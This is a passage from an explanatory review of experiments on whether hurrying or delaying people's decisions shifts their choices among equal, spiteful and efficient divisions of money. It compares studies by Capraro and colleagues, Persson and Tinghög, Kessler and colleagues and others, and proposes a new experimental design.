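Each point was worth 9 cents to the American participants and 3 cents to the Indian ones, which gave the payments similar buying power. Before starting, everyone learned that option A would always be (10, 10), so they could have favored it before reading option B. Hurried participants could still answer after their timer ran out.

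The time rules had a large effect on speed. Hurried people took 2.1 seconds per choice on average, untimed people 5.4 seconds and waiting people 22.6 seconds. The main analysis compared 97 hurried people with 87 waiting people in the United States, and 63 hurried people with 69 waiting people in India.

People who had to wait were more likely to get the efficiency label under both the model-based and choice-based methods (both p < 0.01). They were less likely to get the equality label under the model-based method and the spite label under the choice-based method (both p < 0.01). Choice-based equality and model-based spite were also less common among people who waited, but these differences could have been due to chance. Waiting had no significant effect on self-interest (p = 0.83). The effects of waiting did not differ significantly between the two countries.

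Capraro and colleagues reported these results as regression estimates and graphs. An earlier version of the paper, *Deliberation favors social efficiency by helping people disregard their relative shares* (Capraro, Corgnet and colleagues, 2016), has regression tables from which one can estimate what percentage of each group got each label.

| Label | Under 5 seconds | No time rule | At least 15 seconds |
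|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, model-based | 35% | 34% | 53% |
| Efficiency, choice-based | 14% | 20% | 27% |
| Equality, model-based | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Equality, choice-based | 45% | 50% | 39% |
| Spite, choice-based | 39% | 33% | 24% |

### A larger test with a 7-second limit

Persson and Tinghög repeated the comparison with 1,501 people, almost five times as many. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They chose a sample large enough to give them a better than 80 percent chance of detecting an effect half the size of the one Capraro and colleagues had found.

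Of the participants, 751 were asked to answer within 7 seconds. Anyone who ran over saw a reminder to respect the limit and could then answer. The other 750 had to wait 7 seconds before answering. Hurried people took 3.9 seconds on average, and people made to wait took 10.4. Of the hurried people, 89 percent met all six deadlines and another 10 percent missed only one.

The efficiency label was 8 percentage points less common among hurried people under the model-based method (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 13) and 12 points less common under the choice-based method (8 to 17). The equality label was 11 points more common under the model-based method (6 to 16) but only 2 points more common under the choice-based method (2 points less to 7 points more). The spite label was 7 points more common under the choice-based method and equally common under the model-based one. The self-interest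 label did not change significantly.

The same four comparisons were statistically significant in both experiments, and the rest were not significant in either. Two teams working six years apart on different online platforms are unlikely to get such a match by chance. The finding also held when Persson and Tinghög excluded people who were inattentive, late or inconsistent, and when they excluded the fastest responders.

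The effects were smaller in the second experiment, though, with the gap in model-based efficiency falling from about 18 points to 8. This may be partly because small first studies often overestimate effects. Persson and Tinghög's time rules were also milder. Their two groups differed by 6.5 seconds on average, compared with more than 20 for Capraro and colleagues' groups. A third experiment could help separate these explanations, but none seems to have appeared by late 2026.

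### Why the two methods disagree about equality

Both methods used the same answers, yet hurrying clearly made people more egalitarian under one and hardly did so under the other. The table shows how this can happen. It gives the answers of two imaginary people, first when they wait and then when they hurry, in the usual order: (10, 6), (16, 4), (10, 18), (11, 19), (12, 4), (8, 16). Hurrying makes both people refuse (10, 18) and (11, 19).

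| Person | Answers | Model-based label | Choice-based equality? | Choice-based spite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, waiting | A, A, B, B, A, A | Efficiency | Yes | No |
| First, hurried | A, A, A, A, A, A | Equality | Yes | No |
| Second, waiting | A, B, B, B, B, A | Efficiency | No | No |
| Second, hurried | A, B, A, A, B, A | Equality | Yes | Yes |

The model-based method classifies both people as favoring efficiency when they wait and equality when they hurry. The choice-based method already classifies the first person as egalitarian when waiting, because four of the six answers are equal splits, so hurrying removes this person's efficiency label but can't add an equality label. The second person gains both the equality label and the spite label when hurried.

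Persson and Tinghög's own explanation concerns people like the second. Under the model, only someone who takes (10, 6), which hurts the stranger for no gain, can count as spiteful, and very few people do that. The choice-based method, which doesn't require taking (10, 6), labeled 348 people as spiteful, and 47 percent of them counted as egalitarian under the model. Hurried people were also more willing to take (12, 4), which would have left some of them without the fourth equal split they needed for the choice-based equality label.

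The decline in efficiency is the firmer result because it does not depend on how researchers classify the answers. That classification partly determines whether equality or spite takes its place.

Mistakes made in a hurry are unlikely to explain the decline. In each of the three choices where the stranger could get ahead, most of the people who waited took the equal split, and hurried people took it even more often. Careless answers would have moved the share taking the equal split toward 50 percent.

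### Did hurrying or waiting make the difference?

Persson and Tinghög had no untimed group, so they couldn't tell whether hurrying made people more egalitarian or a forced pause made them care more about the total. They also told one group to be fast and the other to think carefully, so some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers expected.

Capraro and colleagues included an untimed group but reported only the comparison between the two timed groups. Judging from the percentages in the first table, most of the difference between the timed groups seems to come from making people wait. Under the model-based method, hurried and untimed people were almost identical, while those who had to wait differed. Under the choice-based method, the share favoring efficiency rose from 14 percent of hurried people to 20 percent of untimed people and 27 percent of those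 who had to wait. These are rough estimates from groups of fewer than 200 people, and the researchers had removed people who broke the time rules from the timed groups. Still, the results fit the idea that deliberation raises concern for the total better than the idea that a deadline reveals a taste for equality. One explanation is that people who choose at their own pace already rely mostly on intuition.

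The average times in the second experiment also fit this interpretation. If Persson and Tinghög's participants would have taken about 5.4 seconds without time constraints, as the untimed people did in 2017, then the hurried group was only 1.5 seconds faster than normal and the waiting group was 5 seconds slower.

Another experiment shows why an untimed group is useful. In *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2026) had 1,120 British adults play a game in which two people compete for a prize. Two peaceful players share the prize, a hostile player takes all of it from a peaceful one, and two hostile players both pay for a fight. Without a time rule, 31 percent chose to be hostile, compared with 40 percent of those given 10 seconds to decide and 24 percent of those made to wait 60 seconds. Hurrying accounted for about 10 points of the 16-point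 gap and waiting for about 7, though the effect of waiting was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The split between the two effects evidently varies by task, so researchers can't assume that it is the same in the six-choice task.

### People who miss the deadline

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if researchers keep everyone they assigned. People who find a choice difficult are more likely to run out of time, so dropping them leaves the hurried group with more people who know quickly what they want. In the hostility experiment, 50 of the 280 people with a 10-second limit missed it. When Bilancini and colleagues left them out, the estimated effect of hurrying fell by more than half and was no longer significant. They argue that people who struggled to answer in time may have felt the pressure most, so an analysis without them would understate its effect.

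In their main analysis, Capraro and colleagues left out everyone who broke a time rule, which reduced the timed groups from 396 people to 316. Including those 80 people made the estimated effect of waiting slightly smaller for efficiency and slightly larger for equality, and all four significant results remained significant at the 1 percent level. Both analyses left out people who failed a comprehension question after making their choices, so the groups may still have differed slightly if the time rules affected who failed.

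Persson and Tinghög kept late responders in their main analysis, which is the better practice. They had to drop people with inconsistent answers from the model-based analysis, and more of these people were in the hurried group. These exclusions can't have created the drop in efficiency, because the drop was larger in the choice-based analysis, which included everybody.

### Participants who had done similar experiments before

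People who have often taken part in such experiments may already have a settled answer, so Capraro and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 100 people who were new to them. The estimated effect of waiting on model-based efficiency was about twice as large as in the full sample, and waiting now lowered equality under both methods. But the effect on choice-based efficiency was no longer significant, and waiting made people slightly more self-interested (p = 0.06).

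If the last result is real, it is a problem for the claim that deliberation favors the total, because deliberation may have led some of the newcomers to act in their own interest. The sample is too small to settle this. It included only 45 American and 55 Indian newcomers, and the researchers divided each group again into people who had to hurry and people who had to wait.

### Do time limits make people intuitive?

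Even a reliable effect of time limits is evidence about intuition only if the limits change how people think. Nobody knows exactly how long an intuitive choice takes, so *Intuition or Deliberation?*, a study of honesty among adolescents, followed earlier researchers and set the limit at about half the average time people took without one. Its participants averaged 2.5 seconds when untimed, so the limit was 1.2 seconds.

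By the same rule, the limit in the six-choice task should be about 2.7 seconds. Capraro and colleagues allowed 5, close to the untimed average of 5.4, and Persson and Tinghög allowed 7, which is longer than people took on average without a limit. Many people still answered well before the limit. Hurried people in the first experiment averaged 2.1 seconds, which is less than half the untimed average, but those in the second averaged 3.9, which is more than half. Persson and Tinghög say they wanted to speed people up without adding too many errors, and they acknowledge that the fastest responders may not have felt any pressure.

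In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) reviewed methods researchers use to make people think more intuitively or more reflectively. They criticized time limits because researchers choose the durations arbitrarily and some participants ignore the limits or misunderstand the task. They also assigned 3,667 people in the United Kingdom to 18 conditions, including two deadlines, two delays and two levels of cognitive load, and gave everyone the same reasoning questions.

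A time rule has little effect if it is close to people's natural pace. The median time spent on the questions was 93 seconds without a rule, 44 seconds with a 10-second limit per question and 37 seconds with a 5-second limit. A compulsory 10-second wait for each question raised the median only to 100 seconds, while a 20-second wait raised it to 139. In the six-choice task, a 7-second wait forces most people to slow down, but a 7-second limit doesn't make the typical person speed up.

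Changing how long people take to decide does not necessarily change how they think. The best direct evidence comes from Bilancini and colleagues' experiment with CRT puzzles, in which hurrying caused more mistakes but not more of the tempting wrong answers. Hurrying seems to have reduced deliberation without increasing reliance on intuition. Waiting improved people's answers, even compared with an untimed group. But as Bilancini and colleagues point out, one could equally assume that time limits work and treat the experiment as a test of the CRT.

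Time pressure and deliberation do not always have opposite effects in other tasks either. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* reports that time pressure made people punish wrongdoing less and deliberation made them punish it more. But deliberation also increased hypocritical punishment, in which people punish others for failing to cooperate when they failed to cooperate themselves, and time pressure did not affect it.

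The two experiments on equality and efficiency therefore provide good evidence that time rules change how people trade equality against efficiency, but weaker evidence that they do so by switching people between intuition and deliberation.

### Most of the effect came from women

Persson and Tinghög found that hurrying changed women's choices much more than men's. Under the model-based method, hurrying made women 12.6 percentage points less likely to get the efficiency label and 16.8 points more likely to get the equality label, compared with 1.4 and 3.3 points for men. Both differences between women and men were statistically significant (p = 0.03 and p = 0.01). The choice-based method showed a similar but weaker pattern, and the differences could have been due to chance.

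They had not planned this comparison, so it is better to treat it as an idea to test than as a finding. They suggest that women may notice inequality more quickly because they have experienced more of it, or that traditional social roles have taught women more than men to dislike it. Neither idea explains why the effect on men should be so close to zero, since men also compare their payoffs with other people's.

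Alternatively, being made to hurry or wait may affect men's and women's thinking differently whatever the task. In Bilancini and colleagues' CRT experiment, waiting helped men but not women solve more puzzles, and hurrying caused more stray errors among women but not men. However, these differences between the sexes were not significant, and in the hostility experiment hurrying mainly affected men, so women do not seem to be more sensitive to deadlines in general.

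### Repugnant transactions and cognitive load

Persson and Tinghög also tested whether the effect extends to efficient transactions that many people find repugnant. After the six choices, the same participants judged four situations, including whether to allow people to buy and sell kidneys and whether a company executive should get a vaccine before others. They also rated four statements, including one that some aspects of humanity are sacred whatever the material gain. The hurried group had 35 seconds for each situation and for one long statement, and 10 seconds for each of the other three statements. The waiting group could not answer until the same amount of time had passed.

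Hurried people chose the efficient option 33 percent of the time and people who waited chose it 31 percent of the time, a small difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If intuition resists such transactions, hurried people should have accepted fewer of them. On the vaccine question alone, 27 percent of hurried people and 21 percent of those who waited accepted the efficient option (p = 0.01). The two groups' average ratings of the statements were almost identical.

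The time rules may have been too weak for this part of the experiment. The typical hurried person answered the longer questions in about 21 seconds, well before the deadline, and the descriptions of costs and benefits may have prompted both groups to reflect. These judgments also always came after the money choices, when the instruction to hurry may have had less effect.

The result could also mean that more time does not weaken strong moral feelings. Persson and Tinghög mention the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people mostly use moral reasoning to justify the reaction they already have. On that theory, a person disgusted by kidney sales would use the extra time to find reasons against them. The same could happen in decisions about money, but in those decisions extra time was associated with different choices. Persson and Tinghög conclude that the distinction between intuition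 and deliberation is useful in some circumstances but is not a general guide to economic behavior.

Before the time-limit experiment, the researchers ran a similar one in person using cognitive load, and they planned to publish the two together. Because load involves no deadline, a matching result would have made the case for the dual-process account much stronger. But they found no significant effect of load on how people divided money or on their views about repugnant transactions.

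Persson and Tinghög are reluctant to interpret this result because they doubt the quality of the data. In this experiment, 41 percent of the people under load and 22 percent of those without it failed an attention check, compared with about 5 percent in the online experiment. Inconsistent answers were also slightly more common without load (18 percent) than with it (15 percent), although load should have made them more common. Persson and Tinghög left the experiment out of their main results but put the data online. They say that, taken at face value, the experiment suggests that cognitive load has no large effect, but a smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed among such inattentive participants.

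## Whether the quick response is equality or not falling behind others

A label such as "equality" or "spite" combines six answers, so it does not show which choices haste changed. Persson and Tinghög also reported each choice separately. The table gives the percentage of people who took the equal split, (10, 10). The last two columns show how option B's total compares with the equal split's 20 points, and how many more points option B gives the chooser than the stranger.

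| Option B | Hurried | Made to wait | p | Total compared with (10, 10) | Chooser's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 6) | 88% | 89% | 0.42 | −4 | +4 |
| (16, 4) | 64% | 65% | 0.68 | 0 | +12 |
| (10, 18) | 64% | 56% | 0.002 | +8 | −8 |
| (11, 19) | 62% | 52% | < 0.001 | +10 | −8 |
| (12, 4) | 70% | 77% | 0.002 | −4 | +8 |
| (8, 16) | 92% | 86% | < 0.001 | +4 | −8 |

This analysis was unplanned, and running six tests raises the risk of a chance finding. But the four differences remain significant even if one divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six.

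Haste made equal splits more common only in the three choices where option B puts the stranger ahead. If the quick response were to favor equality itself, hurried people should also have refused (12, 4) more often, but they refused it less often. Haste made people pick the efficient option less often in all four choices that changed, including the one with (12, 4), where the equal split is the efficient option.

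The clearest evidence comes from (11, 19), which is better for both people than the alternative, so the only reasons to refuse it are equality and spite. Slightly more than half of the people who waited refused it, and haste raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

The extra point for the chooser seems to have mattered little. Among hurried people, 64 percent refused (10, 18), where they had nothing to gain, and 62 percent refused (11, 19). *Social preferences shaped by conflicting motives* gives an everyday version of (10, 18): a person buys a camera and then learns that a colleague may have paid less for the same model. The colleague's saving costs the first buyer nothing but makes their own deal look worse.

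Guessing would pull every share toward 50 percent, so it cannot explain the three rises, which moved away from 50. It could explain the fall from 77 to 70 percent on (12, 4), but only if about a quarter of hurried people guessed. That much guessing would also have cut refusals of (10, 6) from 89 to about 79 percent, but they fell only to 88. However, people may guess more on hard choices, and (12, 4) is harder than (10, 6) because it offers the chooser 2 extra points.

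### Less concern for the total, or more for being ahead?

A stronger desire to come out ahead of the stranger would explain only some of the effects of haste. It would make people refuse (10, 18), (11, 19) and (8, 16) more often and accept (12, 4) more often, as they did. But it would also make them accept (16, 4) more often, since that offers the biggest lead, and they did not.

If haste makes people care less about the total, choices about (16, 4) should not change, because it has the same total as the equal split. Choices about (11, 19) should change most, because the totals differ most there. Both predictions are correct. The one exception is (10, 6), which wastes 4 points. Hurried people should have chosen it more often but did not, perhaps because so few people are tempted to hurt a stranger for no gain.

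The table therefore favors the idea that haste weakens concern for the total, but two-person choices can't settle the matter. The chooser's lead is own − other and the total is own + other, so

lead = 2 × own − total.

Wanting a bigger lead is therefore equivalent to wanting more for oneself and a smaller total. The same holds in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Raising α and lowering β by the same amount d adds d × (own − other) to the chooser's utility, whoever is ahead, and this equals 2d × own − d × total. Someone who becomes a little more spiteful thus makes the same choices as someone who becomes a little more selfish and a little less concerned about the total.

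The extra weight on the chooser's own payoff could distinguish a greater wish to be ahead from a weaker concern for the total alone. Only (16, 4) raises that payoff by much, so the comparison depends largely on one choice. That choice may also have stayed the same because few people were close to indifferent about it.

Less concern for the total also does not explain why so many people refuse (11, 19). Since 52 percent refused it after waiting, a dislike of being behind seems to affect people whether they decide quickly or slowly. Extra time appears to lead a minority of them to give the total more weight.

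### Relative and absolute payoffs

If people compare shares automatically but have to think about totals, as Capraro and colleagues speculate, equality and spite would both be quick because they depend on comparing shares. Self-interest would be slow, like efficiency, because it also depends on an absolute amount, the chooser's own payoff.

They offer two possible explanations, both speculative. People may have to convert any amount into a relative value before they can make sense of it. Or comparisons may stir more emotion than absolute amounts do, so that ignoring them means holding back an emotional response.

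This reading fits the refusals of (11, 19), because that option gives both people more points and leaves the chooser worse off only relative to the other person. It fits (12, 4) less well. If people need time to take their own absolute payoff into account, hurried people should have cared less about the 2 extra points, but more of them chose (12, 4). Perhaps they wanted to be ahead rather than to have more points, but then they should also have chosen (16, 4) more often.

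If people are quick to object only when they get less than others, "fairness" may be the wrong word for their response. Shaw and Choshen-Hillel (2017), in *It's not fair*, studied what people infer about someone who objects to unequal shares. They hypothesized that people would see an objection to getting more than others as a sign of fairness, but not an objection only to getting less.

### Is it easier to enjoy being ahead without thinking?

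The result for (12, 4) suggests that haste weakens people's reluctance to be ahead. Van den Bos, Peters and colleagues (2006) had already proposed a reason in *On preferences and doing the right thing*. They argued that someone who gets more than a comparable person first feels pleased, and that it takes mental capacity to realize the arrangement is unfair and so feel less pleased. People who are short of capacity should therefore be more satisfied with being ahead.

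They tested this in three experiments with 460 students in Amsterdam. In one, students imagined a summer job that paid them a bonus of 500 guilders, while an equally hardworking colleague got 250, 500 or 750. In another, they imagined paying a rent of 750 guilders while a neighbor paid 500, 750 or 1,000 for a comparable house. In the third, they answered quiz questions and learned that they would get three bonuses, while another participant who had done equally well would get one, three or five.

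The researchers limited some students' thinking by having them memorize eight symbols instead of one or, in the rent experiment, by telling them to answer as quickly as possible. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7, first for students whose thinking was not limited and then for those whose thinking was.

| Situation | Ahead | Equal | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined bonus | 3.0, then 4.0 | 6.5, then 6.3 | 1.6, then 2.0 |
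| Imagined rent | 3.8, then 4.7 | 4.7, then 4.1 | 2.0, then 1.5 |
| Quiz bonus | 4.6, then 5.1 | 5.3, then 5.0 | 3.9, then 3.7 |

Only the changes in the "ahead" column were statistically significant. A fourth experiment found the same effect with real cash. Forty students in Utrecht tasted chocolates for a promised 3 euros, and then the experimenter put 4 euros in front of each student and 2 in front of an actor posing as another participant. Students who had been memorizing ten brand names rated their satisfaction at 5.5, compared with 4.8 for those memorizing one. Both groups rated the payment as equally just. Justice ratings didn't differ in the quiz experiment either, so being mentally busy made people happier with an unfair advantage without making them think it was fairer.

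Students did not like equal shares any better when their thinking was limited, which counts against the idea that people's first preference is for equality. They disliked being behind about as much in both conditions, as one would expect if that reaction takes no effort.

However, the students in these experiments had no say in the division, and being satisfied with an advantage is different from choosing one. According to *Advantageous Inequity Aversion Does Not Always Exist*, people seemed to dislike being ahead when they decided the allocation themselves and to prefer it when they did not.

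Experiments in which people do choose give mixed results on whether quick responses favor being ahead. In *Affect and fairness*, people playing a series of small dictator games chose the fair allocation more often under heavy cognitive load. Time pressure also increased children's dislike of being ahead. Rushing Persson and Tinghög's participants did not change how often they chose (16, 4), but it made them choose (12, 4) more often. People may feel a quick pleasure in being ahead, but it does not reliably determine what they choose.

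### Dividing money among other people

A dislike of falling behind cannot affect people who divide money among others and take no share, like the participants in Hsu and colleagues' orphanage experiment.

Schneider and Leland (2019), in *Salience and Social Choice*, compared how more and less reflective people divide money among others. They asked 100 students at a private university in California to make ten choices about how to pay ten other students in the room, and carried out some of the choices. In eight of the choices, the less equal option had the larger total. One of these was between $2 for each of ten people and $5 for each of five. Afterward, the students took the seven-puzzle CRT.

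Students with higher CRT scores chose the larger total more often (a correlation of 0.36) and the more equal option less often (−0.31). These results largely overlap, because the more equal option had the smaller total in eight of the ten choices. CRT scores accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in efficient choices, before any adjustment for numeracy or gender.

The students' choices could not put them behind anybody, so envy cannot explain why low scorers favored the more equal options. They may have valued equality itself or wanted to protect the poorest person, who often got more under the more equal option.

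A larger body of evidence raises doubts about the link between reflection and sharing in general. In a preregistered study using panel data, *Does Cognitive Reflection Relate to Preferences and Socio-Economic Outcomes?*, Fossen, Neyse and Schröder (2025) found that people with higher reflection scores saved more and trusted others more, but could not confirm earlier findings about social preferences.

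Schneider and Leland designed their choices to test a model in which people give extra weight to whatever differences stand out. The model scores how much the difference between two amounts a and b stands out using the formula |a − b| / (a + b). One choice was between $3 for all ten people and an alternative with $5 for five people, $3 for four and nothing for one. The gap between $3 and nothing scores 1, and the gap between $3 and $5 scores only 0.25, so the model predicts people will choose equal pay. Another choice left out the four people who got $3 either way, leaving $3 for six people or $5 for five. There the gap between $3 and $5 stands out more than the gap between five and six people (0.09), so the model predicts people will choose the larger total.

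Under standard theories of social welfare, a person should prefer equality in both choices or efficiency in both. In four of the five tests of this kind, 39 to 56 students switched in the direction the model predicted, and 5 to 9 switched the other way. The published version, *Salience and social choice* (2021), reports three violations of standard theory instead of four. A person's apparent taste for equality thus depends partly on which numbers stand out, such as a payoff of zero.

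The options (10, 10) and (10, 18) differ only in the stranger's payoff, and that difference has a salience score of 8/28, or 0.29. The model therefore predicts that someone dividing money between others will choose the larger total, so salience alone cannot make the equal split the quick response.

### Does concern for the worst-off come first?

Ueshima and Kameda (2021), in *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, tried to observe which consideration affects people first. They had 36 students at the University of Tokyo make 48 choices about how to pay three strangers. For each option, the screen showed the lowest, middle and highest payments, the total, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that Hsu and colleagues also used. One option always had the larger total, and the other had a higher lowest payment and a lower Gini coefficient.

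Students chose the more equal option 73 percent of the time. Their choices were 65 times more likely under a model in which people weigh the lowest payment against the total than under one in which they weigh the spread of payments against the total.

The students answered by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of the two upper corners, while a program recorded the cursor's position 60 times a second. The researchers divided each movement into 101 time steps and estimated, at each step, how strongly each difference between the options pulled the cursor toward the more equal one. The difference in the lowest payment began to have an effect at step 29, about half a second into the choice, and the difference in the Gini coefficient at step 54, about a second in. The average choice took 2 seconds, about as long as hurried people took in Capraro and colleagues' experiment.

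Several things weaken the conclusion that protecting the worst-off is the first response. The differences in lowest payment and in the Gini coefficient were correlated (0.49), which makes their effects hard to separate. For a short time after step 30, a bigger difference in the Gini coefficient seemed to move the cursor toward the less equal option, which Ueshima and Kameda think may be a statistical artifact. Students may also have reacted sooner to a sum in yen than to an unfamiliar index.

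Ueshima and Kameda warn that an early effect is not necessarily intuitive. They point out that concern for the worst-off mainly involves the right temporoparietal junction, the perspective-taking region that Christian and colleagues stimulated.

Hurried people's choices also do not follow maximin when their own payoff is at stake. Maximin favors (11, 19), so a quick concern for the worst-off should have reduced refusals of it, but haste increased them. Haste also led more people to take (12, 4), which leaves the stranger with only 4. Only the extra refusals of (8, 16) fit maximin. Capraro and colleagues likewise found no support for a link between maximin and either intuition or deliberation when they analyzed each choice separately.

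One way to reconcile these results is that people attend early to the poorest person when they divide money among strangers, but to their own position when they are among those being paid. No experiment described here tested both situations with the same people and time limits.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A two-person choice ties together the chooser's own payoff, their lead over the other person and the total, so a better experiment needs a third person. The chooser could receive a fixed 30 points and divide other points between two strangers. The division would not change the chooser's payoff, and they would stay ahead of both strangers whatever they chose. Researchers would randomly assign people to hurry, to wait or to decide at their own pace. The table shows how, under each explanation, hurrying should change the share of people who give each stranger 10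 points.

| Alternative for the two strangers | People are quick to dislike being behind | People are quick to favor equality | People need time to consider the total | People are quick to protect the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 18) | no change | more | more | no change |
| (11, 19) | no change | more | more | fewer |
| (16, 4) | no change | more | no change | more |

The researchers would then repeat the experiment with a fixed payment of 10 points instead of 30, so that every alternative put one of the strangers ahead of the chooser. If people's quick response is to avoid being behind, hurrying them should now make equal splits more common in all three rows.

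The experiment would have to be large. Persson and Tinghög found differences of 6 to 10 percentage points, and an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point difference requires roughly 600 people in each group.

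## What people change when they are given time to reconsider

Researchers need a quick answer and a considered answer from the same person to see who changes their mind and in which direction. *Please Take a Minute* (Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that pays people for both answers.

### Ten prices for an equal split

Participants could give up $1 so that another participant received X dollars. The exchange rate, X, took ten values from 0 to 10 in random order. Participants read a description of the choice for 10 seconds before they saw the rate. They then had 60 seconds to pick an answer and could change it as often as they liked. At the end, the computer randomly drew one question and one of its 60 seconds, and paid out whatever the person had selected at that second. If they had not yet picked anything, neither person earned money from that question. Participants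 therefore had an incentive to answer quickly and to switch as soon as they preferred the other option.

Most participants faced ten dictator games and ten *prisoner's dilemmas*. In the dictator games, the chooser started with X + 1 dollars and the other person with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemmas, both people started with $1 and could give it up, so the outcome depended on both decisions. The researchers told each participant that only the other person's answer at a fixed time, either 15 or 45 seconds in, would count, so nobody had to guess how that answer might change.

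The dictator games are more useful for studying equality because giving always produced an equal split, (X, X), while keeping the dollar produced (X + 1, 0). Sharing reduced the total payout at some rates and increased it at others. The last column of the table uses Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which values the equal split at X and the unequal one at (1 − β)(X + 1). The chooser never gets less than the other player, so α doesn't affect either value.

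| Rate | Sharing | Keeping | Effect of sharing on the total | Sharing is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | β > 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0) | −0.5 | β > 2/3 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 | β > 1/2 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (3, 0) | +1 | β > 1/3 |
| 5 | (5, 5) | (6, 0) | +4 | β > 1/6 |
| 10 | (10, 10) | (11, 0) | +9 | β > 1/11 |

The journal version of *Please Take a Minute* covers 556 people, 346 from a university laboratory and 210 from Mechanical Turk. The next table shows the percentage who gave up the dollar in their first and last answers.

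| Game | Rates | First answer | Last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0 and 0.5 | 20.5% | 15.4% |
| Dictator game | 3 to 10 | 56.0% | 60.4% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 to 2 | 27.6% | 20.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 to 10 | 61.9% | 64.3% |

Kessler and colleagues grouped the rates this way after seeing which way people had moved, which makes the pattern look a little tidier than it was. Their main measure avoids this problem by using all ten rates. In the 2023 draft, each extra dollar on the rate raised the chance of giving in the dictator games by 3.7 percentage points in first answers and 4.8 in last answers. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the figures were 5.0 and 6.2. Last answers were about a quarter more responsive to the rate. In the journal version, which reports the two groups of participants separately, responsiveness in the dictator games rose by about 20 percent for the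 laboratory participants and about 60 percent for the online workers.

According to the 2023 draft, only 16 to 23 percent of people changed their answer in each dictator game, and 31 percent never changed an answer across all ten. People also changed their answers less often with practice.

When given time to reconsider, people chose fewer equal splits that reduced the total and more that increased it, as they would if they gave more weight to the total. If they had turned against equality itself, they would have shared less at every rate. The same would be true if they had become more selfish, because keeping the dollar always paid the chooser more. If they had only come to care more about the other person, they would have shared more at every rate.

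The formula leads to the same conclusion, because no single shift in β can lower sharing at a rate of 0.5 and raise it at a rate of 5. Both can happen only if very high and very low values of β become rarer as people move toward β = 1/2, where they care only about the total.

In the first draft of *Thinking Fast and Slow*, Kessler, Kivimaki and Niederle (2017) concluded that a model with one selfish system and one generous system does not fit such results. They proposed a slow system that gives more weight to efficiency than the fast one does, which agrees with the second half of the view that equality is intuitive and efficiency takes thought. They also suggested that earlier researchers had found that reflection makes people selfish because many of them had used games equivalent to a prisoner's dilemma with a rate of 2, where giving did fall over the minute.

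### Second thoughts or corrected mistakes

People who have to answer fast may click before they have taken in the rate and correct themselves later. Random clicks pull percentages toward 50, so correcting them would lower giving at the wasteful rates and raise it at the productive ones, which is what happened.

In the prisoner's dilemmas, random clicking could explain most of the result. If about a fifth of first answers were random, giving would fall and rise by roughly the observed amounts. The dictator games are harder to explain this way, because 15 percent of first answers would have to be random to account for the fall in giving at the wasteful rates, but 42 percent to account for the rise at the productive ones.

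Kessler and colleagues also treated any second answer given within 5 seconds of the first as the first answer, in case the original click was a mistake. Last answers were then only about 10 percent more responsive to the rate than first answers, though the difference was still statistically significant. In the dictator games, the fall in giving at a rate of zero disappeared, while giving at a rate of 10 still rose by almost 4 points. The researchers call this test conservative, since people can change their minds within 5 seconds. The results still suggest that people become more willing to share when sharing creates money, but their move away from wasteful equal splits may consist mostly of quick corrections.

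The main check for confusion and random clicking was a control condition called "accounts". Online workers saw nearly the same screen as in the dictator game, but both sums of money were theirs. They could give up $1 from account A to receive X dollars in account B, so they earned more by moving the dollar whenever X was 2 or more. If people in the dictator games had needed a minute to work out what the exchange rate meant, or had clicked at random before reading it, people in the accounts condition should also have made better choices as the minute went on.

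In the accounts condition of the 2023 draft, 84 percent of people moved the dollar in their first answer at these rates, and 83 percent did so in their last. In the dictator games, sharing at the same rates rose from 47 to 52 percent. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant. People who changed their answer took about 12 seconds on average to settle on a final one in the accounts condition, compared with 21 in the dictator games.

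This is good evidence that slow arithmetic does not explain why people shared more, but weaker evidence against other kinds of error. About one answer in six in the accounts condition was still losing after a full minute, so some of these workers had misunderstood the task or were not paying attention. The condition also removes the difficult part of the decision, weighing one's own dollar against somebody else's five. A person could understand the rate at once and still need time for that.

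### Reconsidering whether to let someone else get ahead

The chooser in these dictator games could never end up with less than the other person, so a dislike of being behind cannot explain the changes. Krawczyk and Sylwestrzak (2018), in *Exploring the role of deliberation time in non-selfish behavior*, used games in which the chooser could end up behind, and concluded that people dislike this less once they have had time to reconsider.

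In a working paper by Dyrkacz and Krawczyk (2015), 136 people in Warsaw played 28 two-person games, including seven dictator games. In the other 21, one player could either accept a fixed outcome or let the second player choose between two allocations. Each round lasted 60 seconds, and participants could change their answer only once. The computer paid out the answer in place at a randomly chosen second. Half of the first answers in the dictator games came within 3 seconds. Participants revised 9.9 percent of their answers, and about four in five revised at least one.

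The clearest change came in a dictator game with the options (400, 400) and (375, 750), where the chooser could give up 25 points so that the other person gained 350 and moved well ahead. The choice resembles (8, 16) in the six-choice task, though here the chooser gives up much less relative to what the other person gains. Thirteen people changed their answer, all from the equal split to the larger total. About half of them were choosing hypothetically, because the researchers also asked the passive players what they would do. When the researchers doubled the payoffs, answers moved in the same direction, but the change could have been due to chance.

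In another dictator game, the chooser got 400 either way and could let the other person have 750 instead of 400. Hurried people in Persson and Tinghög's experiment were more likely to refuse this, but here the share who gave the other person 750 hardly changed. With so few people making each decision, a difference of 8 points could easily have been missed.

Dyrkacz and Krawczyk also estimated how much weight people gave to the other person's payoff across all the games. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, α was about 0.065 in first answers and 0.027 in final ones, and the final value was not significantly different from zero. Even with an α of 0.065, someone would give up a point only if it narrowed the gap by about 15 points. β also fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30. Both estimates moved toward zero, the value for a purely self-interested person, so they do not by themselves show that people came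 to care more about the total.

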